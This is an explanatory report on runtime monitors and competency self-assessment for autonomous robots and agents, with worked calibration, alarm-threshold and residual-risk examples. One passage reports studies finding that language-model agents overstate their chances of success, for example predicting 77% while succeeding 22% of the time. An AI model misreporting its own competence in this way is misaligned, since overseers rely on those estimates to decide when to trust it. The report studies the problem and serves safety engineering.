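| 80% | 300 | 80% |
| 95% | 500 | 85% |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.07. The CCE is 0.10 and comes from the last row. The estimate in the first row is equally inaccurate, but it is too low, which only causes needless caution. A CCE of zero or less means the monitor's confidence is never too high.

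Suppose the monitors' confidences in two assumptions are 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If they are dependent, the result changes, and the effect varies with whether the proof needs both assumptions or only one, as when a robot has two redundant sensors.

| How the assumptions fail | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.72 | 0.98 |
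| Together whenever possible | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Never together | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. The table supports this for redundant sensors. If fog blinds both, the chance that neither works can be 10%, five times the 2% calculated under independence. But when the proof needs both assumptions, a shared cause means that multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is safe. Multiplying overestimates that chance only if the assumptions tend to fail at different times.

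Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound on the expected calibration error (ECE) of the product of two monitors. If each monitor is never off by more than 0.05 and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14. The proof requires a form of independence and doesn't cover three or more monitors.

Even well-calibrated confidence in the assumptions may be a poor estimate of safety, because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore look for assumptions whose violation usually leads to failure. They tested the framework on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks.

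The first was a car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps. Its engine was weak, so it had to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and the sensor noise were within the verified range. The other tested whether the last six observations fitted the model, which assumed the gentler of two possible hills. Across 2,002 runs, the car still reached the top in 18% of those in which an assumption had failed.

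The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its monitors checked its position and heading, and whether its recent motion fitted the model. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. When an assumption had failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

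| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Model fit only | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

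Multiplying the confidences roughly halved the calibration error for the car. For the vehicle, it barely improved calibration over the state monitor alone, although it did reduce overconfidence. Averaging worked badly because one high confidence can offset a low one. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs recordings of both monitors together, so separate teams can't tune their monitors independently. The vehicle's 3,880 measurements came from only 194 runs, so its results are less certain than they would be with that many separate runs.

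Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the vehicle, this lowered the product's CCE from 0.18 to −0.08 but raised its ECE from 0.11 to 0.31, so the monitor became safe but far too pessimistic. For the car, the CCE hardly changed. The monitor of model fit had become more cautious on average, but its estimates above 90% had become more overconfident.

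### Testing a probabilistic model against observations

A single observation can show that a robot's motion doesn't fit its equations. A Markov chain is harder to refute, because an unlikely transition may occur by chance even if the model is correct. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how well such a model has predicted the system's steps so far.

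Before each step, the monitor records the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next states. After the step, it calculates a score. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the state that occurred counts as 1 and every other state as 0. In the earlier example, the delivery robot at the crossing reaches the gate next with probability 0.80, stays at the crossing with probability 0.15 and fails with probability 0.05. If it reaches the gate, the score is

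(0.80 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065

If it stays at the crossing, the score is 1.365. A correct model would average 0.335 over many crossings. If the true probabilities on market day are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model's average rises to 0.735. A perfect model would average 0.58 that day because the crossing has become less predictable, so only 0.155 of the model's average comes from its own errors.

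The monitor reports an interval around the average score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, but a monitor looks after every step and so has many chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with the guarantee

Pr(at every time *t*, the true average lies in the interval for *t*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *δ* is an error probability chosen in advance. The guarantee needs scores with fixed limits, but the true probabilities may change from step to step. The monitor must be able to observe the system's state fully, which a robot with a camera often can't do.

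This protection makes the intervals wide. With *δ* at 5%, the formula gives a margin of about 0.44 after 100 ordinary crossings and 0.09 after 1,000. A monitor that starts on market day needs about 140 crossings to show that the model is wrong. If it has already recorded 1,000 ordinary crossings, it needs about 280, because the earlier crossings dilute the market-day ones. Restarting the monitor every morning would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of error.

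A high score may reflect an unpredictable world, so Henzinger and colleagues also built a monitor that compares two models on the same observations. They tested it on eight Markov chains from a standard collection for the model checker PRISM, which they corrupted either by inverting the transition probabilities, so that likely steps became unlikely, or by adding smaller random errors. The monitor rated the inverted models worse than every reference model after an average of 29 to 78 observations. The random errors took longer to detect, and in three of the eight chains, 1,000 observations were not enough to distinguish the slightly corrupted model from the true one. Each update took only about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible states.

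Some errors in a model matter much more than others. In one example from Henzinger and colleagues, the model gives a 90% chance of staying safe because it contains a group of states that the system supposedly never leaves. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One is harmless because it stays inside the group, but the other leads out of it towards an unsafe state, so the true chance of staying safe forever is zero. A weighted version of the monitor, which gives such exits more influence, detected the mismatch earlier. The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic way to derive the weights from a specification.

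### Choosing the alarm threshold

An engineer still has to decide how low the confidence estimate may fall before the robot reacts. Suppose a needless stop wastes one minute and a failure is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. If the confidence *p* is accurate, continuing has an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *p*) minutes, so the robot should stop whenever *p* is below 0.999. None of the monitors for the car or the underwater vehicle is accurate enough for such a threshold. In the worst of ten confidence bands, the product overstated safety by 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using these monitors as an early warning instead of a final judgement on safety.

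When a fault is rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose brakes are weak on 100 of 100,000 trips, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 2% of the other trips. The monitor then raises 95 justified alarms and 1,998 false ones. A dispatcher who finds that only one alarm in 22 is real may start to ignore them.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 100,000 trips if the errors were independent. It would also lower the detection rate from 95% to 86%. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot would react 0.2 seconds later, so at 2 metres per second it would need another 0.4 metres of clearance. Errors with a lasting cause, such as the TaxiNet guard's errors in fog, aren't independent, so the real reduction in false alarms may be much smaller.

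### Choosing a fallback

A monitor can report that the brakes have weakened without determining how the vehicle should respond. Leahy and colleagues list some options: the vehicle could brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They consider it difficult to identify and verify the right fallback.

The robot can brake earlier if it can measure how weak its brakes are and give its controller the new value. If the braking is still getting worse, no fixed value is safe and the robot should stop. Stopping requires a safe place to do so, which a robot in the middle of a road doesn't have. The robot can avoid hazardous conditions only if it can recognise them in advance.

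The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. A Simplex switch can hand control to a verified backup that brakes, but if the engineers proved that backup safe with the old braking value, its safe set now includes unsafe states. Engineers can find this problem by listing the assumptions of every fallback beside the alarms that trigger it.

A system that misdiagnoses its situation can choose a harmful fallback, as happened in a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator the following month, the driverless car's software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

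Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it. A designer could require the car to confirm this before it moves, whatever type of impact the software has detected. If the sensors can't confirm it, the car should stay still and call for help.

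## How a system assesses its own competence

A runtime monitor can report that the brakes still match the proof, but a dispatcher also has to decide whether to send the robot out. That decision needs a forecast for one particular trip. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, divide the methods for producing such forecasts into three families:

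- Test-based methods compare predicted or observed behaviour with a standard. For example, the delivery robot might simulate 100 trips and count how many arrive within ten minutes.
- Learning-based methods train a model on past tasks, so that it can recognise the conditions in which the system tends to fail.
- Knowledge-based methods reason from facts that experts have recorded, such as what each skill requires and how often it works.

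Suppose experts have recorded that the robot crosses the road successfully 95% of the time, opens the gate 90% of the time and sets the parcel down safely 98% of the time. A knowledge-based system can multiply these figures to forecast success on 84% of trips. The multiplication is wrong if one cause, such as heavy rain, affects all three skills. The figures may also not exist, and *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) criticises an earlier framework for relying on prior knowledge that isn't always available.

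### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a mainly test-based framework that splits a system's confidence into five factors, shown here for their doughnut truck.

| Factor | Question | Possible problem for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task? | The rewards ignore fuel, which the owner wants to save |
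| Model validity | Do the model's predictions fit what the truck observes? | The gang moves faster than the model allows |
| Solver quality | Is the planning program good enough for this task? | It looks only three steps ahead |
| Expected outcome | Given the model and the plan, how good are the likely results? | Only one road leads to the destination |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone? | Other trucks have met ambushes at a certain bridge |

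Only the scores for solver quality and expected outcome have worked-out formulas. For model validity, Israelsen and colleagues suggest testing statistically whether the model could have produced the logs of past trips, but a truck in a new town has no such logs. Intent alignment is even harder to score, because an evaluator would have to check that the model includes everything that matters to the user, and the researchers know of no technique for that. A truck can therefore have excellent scores on the two computable factors and still carry out the wrong task.

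### The outcome score on ten deliveries

To calculate the expected outcome, the system simulates the task many times with its own plan and records the return of each run, which is the sum of its rewards. A person sets the minimum acceptable return, *z*\*. The formula then compares two averages over all runs:

*U* = average amount by which the return exceeds *z*\*, counting 0 for runs that fall short

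*L* = average amount by which the return falls short of *z*\*, counting 0 for runs that exceed it

score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls below the minimum, to 1, when every run exceeds it. This is the simplest case of the full formula, which also has a setting for how steeply the score changes around zero.

With the truck's usual rewards (1,000 points for arriving, −100 for each step and −1,000 for capture) and *z*\* set to zero, a run is acceptable if the truck arrives within ten steps. Here are ten invented runs.

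| Result | Returns |
|---|---|
| Seven arrivals in good time | 600, 500, 500, 400, 300, 200, 100 |
| One late arrival | −200 |
| Two captures | −1,300, −1,500 |

The seven good runs exceed the minimum by 2,600 points in total, so *U* is 260. The other three fall short by 3,000 points in total, so *L* is 300. The score is (260 − 300) / (260 + 300), or −0.07. It is negative even though seven of the ten deliveries met the standard, because the shortfall from the two captures alone is larger than the combined surplus from the seven good runs.

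The score depends heavily on the minimum acceptable return. If the owner accepts any return above −500, *U* rises to 640 and *L* falls to 180, and the same ten runs score 0.56. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that only counts successes and failures. With seven successes and three failures, it gives 0.4 on the same scale. This version suits tasks where the margin of success or failure doesn't matter.

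A dispatcher should not read the score as a probability, because plans with very different chances of loss can have the same score. A plan that gains 100 points on 99% of runs and loses 3,300 on the rest scores 0.5. So does a plan that loses 50 points on 99% of runs and gains 14,850 on the rest. Most owners would feel very differently about these two plans. The sign of the score shows only whether the average return is above or below the minimum, because *U* − *L* is the difference between them. Even after a perfect score from ten runs, the failure rate in the simulator could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

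### When the planner is at fault

The outcome score evaluates the plan the system has, whether or not that plan is good. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on an easy road network with several escape routes, where a good plan usually succeeds. They then stopped the planning program before it had converged on a settled plan. With the unfinished plan, every return was below zero, so the outcome score was −1.

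The −1 is a correct forecast for that plan. But a dispatcher who sees only this number may conclude that the delivery is too dangerous and cancel it, when the truck just needs more time to plan. The solver-quality score can show whether the problem is the danger or the planning time.

That score compares the truck's planner with a slower, trusted one. Running the trusted planner before each delivery would defeat the purpose of using a faster one, so the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained two neural networks to predict its returns on new road networks. The score measures how much the truck's simulated returns differ from this prediction. It ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners are equally good.

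In two experiments the researchers simulated both planners directly, without the neural networks. They varied how many steps ahead the truck's planner looked.

| Steps ahead | Score with 13 intersections | Score with 45 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.43 |

A planner that looks ten steps ahead matches the trusted planner in the small town but does badly in the large one. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. The researchers think that planners that look moderately far ahead detect the danger of capture and delay, losing points at every step, while the planner that barely looks ahead keeps driving.

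The printed formula for this score doesn't reproduce the paper's worked examples, so an engineer who implements the score should test it on those examples. The formula subtracts the means in the wrong order, so a worse planner would score above 1, and it divides by 5 when it should multiply by 5 to match the examples.

A good solver score means only that the truck plans about as well as the trusted planner, which may be poor. The solver score and the outcome score also both depend on the model. If the gang's speed is set too low in the model, the truck can have a converged plan and a high outcome score and still be caught.

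### Tracking assumptions during the task

Israelsen and colleagues doubted that a system could check all its design assumptions. Cao and colleagues' method, assumption-alignment tracking, checks the assumptions that designers can test and learns from past runs how much violations matter. It estimates whether the robot will finish its task on time, which the monitors of proof assumptions do not do.

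1. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's software, such as "the camera has little noise" and "the wheels turn at the expected speed". They write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each assumption they can test. They also write progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and can pick up problems that nobody listed.
2. The robot does the task many times under varied conditions. At each moment it records the checkers' results, together with the ratio between the time the rest of the task really took and the time the planner had predicted.
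3. On a new run, the robot finds the past moments with the most similar results and uses their ratios to correct the planner's current prediction.

Suppose the delivery robot has been travelling for two minutes, and its planner predicts six more. The three most similar moments have ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, which give total times of 8.6, 9.2 and 11.6 minutes. The method gives closer matches more weight, here 50%, 30% and 20%. Only the first two times are within the ten-minute limit, so the predicted chance of success is their combined weight, 80%.

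Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to its charger, a simulated robot in a grid maze, and a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within five minutes. For the driving robot, they ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and drift. Runs with more violations tended to take longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They trained the predictor on two of the mazes and tested it on the other two. For the arm, they used 30 training runs and 30 test runs.

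In all three tasks, the method distinguished well between eventual successes and failures by halfway through the allowed time. For the driving robot and the arm, the alignment checkers could do this near the start, long before the progress checkers. The maze robot needed longer because it could sense only the squares around it.

The alignment checkers also reacted faster to sudden changes. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, their predicted chance of success fell at once. A predictor that used only progress kept giving a high chance of success for much longer, because the robot had done well in the first minute.

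The self-assessment needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the driving robot's software. Some of that code may be unnecessary, since the sensor checkers alone worked nearly as well as the full set in this task. They might not do as well on a robot whose faults are mainly mechanical.

### Aircraft and robots that learn

A machine that learns its behaviour may lack what is needed to calculate the original outcome score. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) used a simulated drone that surveys several targets in changing wind. A neural network trained on random flights predicts how each action will change the drone's state. The planner generates random sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again.

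This drone has no table of transition probabilities and no fixed policy. Designers tune its rewards until it flies well, so a return of zero has no stable meaning. Conlon and colleagues therefore use generalized outcome assessment, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best instead of adding up rewards. Here is an invented forecast for a mission with three targets.

| Outcome | Rank | Share of simulated runs |
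|---|---|---|
| Drone lost | 0 | 5% |
| No target found | 1 | 10% |
| One target found | 2 | 15% |
| Two targets found | 3 | 40% |
| All three found | 4 | 30% |

If the user requires at least two targets, the minimum rank is 3. In Israelsen and colleagues' formula, an outcome exactly at the minimum counts 1, the next rank up counts 2, and so on, so *U* is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2, or 1.0. Outcomes below the minimum count by how many ranks they fall short, so *L* is 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3, or 0.5. The score is 0.33. Using ranks also involves a judgement that is easy to miss, because this calculation treats losing the drone as only three times as bad as finding one target too few.

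Conlon and colleagues report that their assessment captured changes in the drone's ability to achieve the outcomes important to the mission. They tested it only in simulation. The neural network produces both the plan and the forecast, so a gust unlike anything in its training data could make both wrong.

A forecast can also go out of date during the task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of falling debris in a search-and-rescue mission and proposes monitoring how well the robot's predictions match what happens. Israelsen and colleagues suggest repeating the full outcome assessment only after a surprising observation, which saves computing time.

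Policies that turn camera images directly into movements often have no explicit model to simulate, so researchers look for warning signs in the policy itself. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained only on successful runs, which raises an alarm when the policy's inputs or outputs look unfamiliar. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector trained on both successful and failed runs. It uses the internal signals of a vision-language-action policy to estimate the risk of failure, including on tasks absent from its training data.

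Both teams use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from successful runs. This limits how often the detector interrupts a run that would have succeeded, provided that the new run comes from the same distribution. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. Even a detector that never raises an alarm would meet the limit, so a buyer should also ask for the detection rate. The detector trained only on successes can also mistake an unfamiliar way of succeeding for a failure, or miss a failure that resembles past successes.

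### Planners that ask for help

A robot can also ask a person when its instructions are unclear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model lists several possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each. Conformal prediction then removes the implausible ones. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

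Suppose an engineer collects 19 practice scenes and notes the model's confidence in the correct step for each. The engineer then sets the threshold at the second-lowest figure, say 0.25. The ranking argument used for the 19 pairs of braking runs also applies here, so the correct step in a new scene from the same pool falls below the threshold at most 2 times in 20 and stays on the list at least 90% of the time.

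Someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the table. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.45 and the metal one 0.40, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The 90% applies to the choice of step, assuming the person answers correctly, and not to whether the robot picks up the bowl. It holds even when the language model's confidence figures are useless, but then so many options stay on the list that the robot asks nearly every time. The number of questions therefore matters as much as the success rate.

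### Whether language-model agents can predict their success

Engineers could ask a language model how likely it is to complete a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Some models made better decisions after failing.

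Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work, instead of asking whether it was correct, produced better-calibrated estimates. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, when the agents had more information, though the difference wasn't always significant.

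Both studies predate the models of mid-2026, so their figures may not apply to current agents. An engineer relying on such estimates should measure them again for each new model, on tasks like those it will do.

### Testing a self-assessment

An evaluator can test a self-assessment by applying the Brier score to a record of forecasts and results. With only two outcomes, success and failure, the score simplifies to the average of

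(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of success and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent succeeds on six tasks out of ten.

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 80% for five tasks, of which four succeed, and 40% for five, of which two succeed | 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 | 0.20 |

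The agents in the second and third rows are both calibrated, but only the third agent's forecasts separate easier tasks from harder ones and so help people choose between them. Forecasting 50% for every task gives no information, yet it scores 0.25, which is better than the overconfident agent's score in the first row. An agent with a success rate of 22% that forecast 77% every time would score 0.47.

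Six successes in ten tasks cast serious doubt on a forecast of 90%, because a system with that success rate would succeed six times or fewer in only about 1% of such tests. Ten tasks are too few to confirm a success rate of 60%, however, because the 95% confidence interval extends from 26% to 88%.

A good Brier score doesn't mean that the agent is competent. A robot that always fails and always forecasts 0% has a perfect score. Israelsen and colleagues describe a broader set of tests from the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA asked its research teams to measure four properties:

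- Coverage: does the assessment include everything that affects competence?
- Correctness: does it get the effect of each influence right?
- Fidelity: does it predict the level of competence accurately?
- Reliability: does the system keep performing at the level it reported?

The Brier score measures the fidelity of a system's forecasts of its own performance, but not their coverage. A delivery robot could score well all summer even if its self-assessment doesn't account for ice. An evaluator can test coverage by creating each condition on a list of known hazards and checking whether the forecast changes.

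### The study of 255 supervisors

An accurate forecast is useful only if it improves people's decisions. In 2019, Israelsen tested this with 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the results. Each participant looked at 40 maps showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and decided whether to send the truck or cancel the delivery. Participants earned points for each successful delivery, lost many if the gang caught the truck, and lost a few if they cancelled.

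Participants saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither. The scores appeared as short verbal ratings. People who saw scores earned clearly higher totals than those who saw none and said they trusted the truck slightly more, but they took about as long to decide.

The two published accounts differ on which scores produced the improvement. Israelsen and Ahmed credit it to the presence of either score or both. The 2024 paper by Israelsen and colleagues reports that the group that saw both did significantly better than the other groups. The study therefore supports giving people both scores, but it isn't proof that one is enough.

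The verbal ratings may also have limited what people could do with the forecasts. If a delivery earns 1 point, a capture loses 4 and a cancellation loses 0.25, sending the truck is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 75%. A supervisor can't tell from a rating such as "fairly confident" whether the chance is that high.

Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign that people adjusted their expectations to the truck's real ability. An average can't confirm this, because well-adjusted trust should rise for easy deliveries and fall for dangerous ones. The participants were also online workers who had no real truck or cargo and no boss to answer to. Most importantly, Israelsen and Ahmed explain that their work on the two scores treats the other factors as ideal, as if the model described the task perfectly. The study shows that people can benefit from a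 good forecast, as the smaller experiment with the robot among the craters suggested. It doesn't show that a truck on a real road would produce one.

Israelsen and colleagues cite two later studies that had similar findings and partly address these limits. One compared real reports with random ones, and the other used a physical robot whose successes and failures people could see.

### Unknown faults, overconfidence and too many questions

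Assumption-alignment tracking failed in two tests. In the first, Cao and colleagues damaged a wheel of the simulated robot after 60 seconds, so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the predictor kept forecasting success for a long time because the training runs contained only milder damage. In the second, a person moved each block just before the robot arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects didn't work as intended, and with the alignment checkers alone, the system continued to predict success. The progress checkers detected within 30 to 40 seconds that the robot was making no progress.

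Progress is therefore a useful but slow safeguard against faults that nobody foresaw. Losing half a minute is acceptable for a robot arm but often not for an aircraft. Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions should also check whether current conditions resemble the training data. If they don't, the dispatcher should see a forecast of "unknown" instead of a percentage.

A system is often overconfident for the simpler reason that it judges itself with the same model it uses to plan. If the delivery robot's map omits a flight of steps, all 100 simulated trips may succeed, and running 10,000 more would not reveal the omission. Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Low scores for model validity or solver quality can indicate that a high outcome score is unreliable, but the researchers acknowledge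 that this safeguard is limited because most of the data come from the system's own version of the task.

Results from real trips are a better check, and the operator can use them to recalibrate the forecasts, as Ruchkin and colleagues did with their monitors. The recalibration works on average for trips like the recorded ones, but it doesn't show which trips will fail.

A cautious system can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars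 waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

Each request may have been sensible by itself, but too many cars had the same question at once. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 arrive per minute. After two minutes, about 120 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one stands at the intersection for three minutes before the request reaches a person.

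A test with one car would not reveal this problem, however well calibrated the car's confidence was. Operators need to test the whole fleet with an event that affects every car at once, and to decide what a car should do if its request goes unanswered. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller, and that it was adapting them to its current size. It was also giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the lights were out. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check at these intersections, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars can handle them well enough without it.

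## Combining the evidence in one safety argument

To approve a robot for service, someone has to combine the proof, the tests, the monitors and the self-assessment into one argument, because each covers a gap that the others leave.

### The case for complementarity

Israelsen and colleagues describe formal analysis and their own self-confidence framework as complementary "stool legs". Formal methods can give yes-or-no guarantees when nothing in a task depends on chance, and some planning tools can show why a robot can't meet all its requirements at once. But someone has to translate the task into logic, and the calculations scale badly in uncertain problems like the doughnut truck's, so engineers often settle for a bound on the probability of failure or a cautious simplification. Self-assessment avoids much of this work because it simulates the task with the model and plan the robot already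 has, and the same program can assess many different trips.

Rare events still require the proof. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-assessment needs about 5,000 simulated runs without a collision to show that the collision rate in its simulator is below 6 in 10,000. The braking proof covers every run of its model, however rare, but doesn't estimate how long today's crowds will delay a parcel. It therefore makes sense to use proofs for rare and severe failures, and self-assessment for common failures that depend on the day's conditions.

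Self-assessment still needs a person to set the minimum acceptable result. Israelsen and colleagues expect that finding knowledgeable, unbiased evaluators to do this could sometimes be very difficult. Their framework also assesses only decisions and assumes that perception works, so its scores don't account for a camera that misses cyclists.

### Residual risk

Suppose an assumption of the proof fails on 2% of missions. The monitors detect 90% of these failures in time, and 30% of the undetected ones cause harm. The residual risk is

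0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000 missions. This calculation takes for granted that the fallback always works. If the fallback itself causes harm in 5% of the cases in which a monitor correctly triggers it, that adds 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.05, or 9 in 10,000, which is more than the monitors' misses contribute.

The 90% may also be wrong. Suppose half of the assumption failures happen in heavy rain, which also blurs the camera that the monitors use. If the monitors detect 90% of failures in dry weather but only 10% in rain, they detect 50% overall, and the risk from missed failures becomes

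0.02 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 30 in 10,000. That is five times the first estimate, and a developer who tests the monitors only in dry weather will still report 90%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause (the rain) both creates the danger and disables the protection against it.

Adding another safeguard doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the monitors detect 90% of failures, and a self-assessment before departure cancels 60% of the missions on which an assumption would fail. The benefit of adding the self-assessment depends on whether it cancels the missions on which the monitors would miss the failure.

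| Failures that the self-assessment misses | Harm per 10,000 planned missions |
|---|---|
| None of those that the monitors miss | 0 |
| 40% of those that the monitors miss (independent errors) | 2.4 |
| All of those that the monitors miss | 6 |

In the last row, the self-assessment cancels 120 missions but prevents none of the 6 harmful ones, because the monitors would have caught all 120.

### When the evidence shares a model

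The case in the last row is realistic because the proof, the monitors and the self-assessment may all rely on the same faulty model. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has blind spots and conclude that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

An operator still needs both the proof and the forecast, because they answer different questions, but their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. An engineer can look for shared weaknesses by listing where each piece of evidence gets its inputs. For the delivery robot, the list might look like this:

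| Evidence | Braking strength | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Manufacturer's figure | Not used |
| Self-assessment | Manufacturer's figure | City map |
| Brake monitor | Wheel-speed sensor | Not used |
| Supervised test trips | Real pavement | Real streets |

The proof and the self-assessment both rely on the manufacturer's braking figure, so worn brakes undermine both. The brake monitor can reveal the wear because it measures how quickly the wheels slow down. On ice, though, the wheels may lock while the robot keeps sliding, and the wheel-speed sensor then indicates a perfect stop. Only the test trips would reveal a flight of steps missing from the city map. In each column, the engineer needs at least one source that can expose an error in the others.

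### What false alarms cost

An operator could reduce the risk by making the monitors more sensitive, but each false alarm may end a mission that would have succeeded. In the table below, the robot abandons its mission whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and the stricter setting detects more failures but also produces more false alarms.

| Per 10,000 missions | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
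| Failures detected | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Harmful missions | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms | 490 (5% of sound missions) | 1,470 (15%) |
| Missions without an alarm | 9,330 | 8,340 |

The stricter setting prevents three harmful missions and causes 980 more needless stops, or about 330 for each harmful mission it prevents. This is probably worthwhile if the parcels are books. But if one parcel in 300 contains medicine that somebody urgently needs, the extra stops leave about three people without it, and the stricter setting may cause as much harm as it prevents.

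### Measuring the detection rate

The calculation depends on the monitors' detection rate, which is hard to measure because measuring it requires real failures. To be 95% confident that the monitors detect at least 90% of failures, a developer needs to see them detect 29 in a row. At a failure rate of 2%, that takes about 1,450 missions. For a detection rate of at least 99%, the developer needs 299 detections in a row, which takes about 15,000 missions.

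Missed failures are also easy to overlook in the records. Suppose 200 failures occur in 10,000 missions and the monitors detect 100 of them, a true detection rate of 50%. Of the 100 they miss, 30 cause harm and get noticed. The other 70 cause no harm, so nobody learns that an assumption failed. The log then contains only 130 failures, and the detection rate appears to be 77%. To estimate the true rate, someone has to check the assumptions separately on a random sample of missions, for instance by testing the brakes and the pavement with other equipment.

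Injecting faults is quicker. A team can deliberately weaken the brakes 299 times in a few weeks and know exactly when each fault began. However, the result covers only the faults the team thought of, so a team that never considers rain will not discover that it blurs the camera. Cao and colleagues' test with the damaged wheel showed that injected faults also need to be as varied and severe as real ones.

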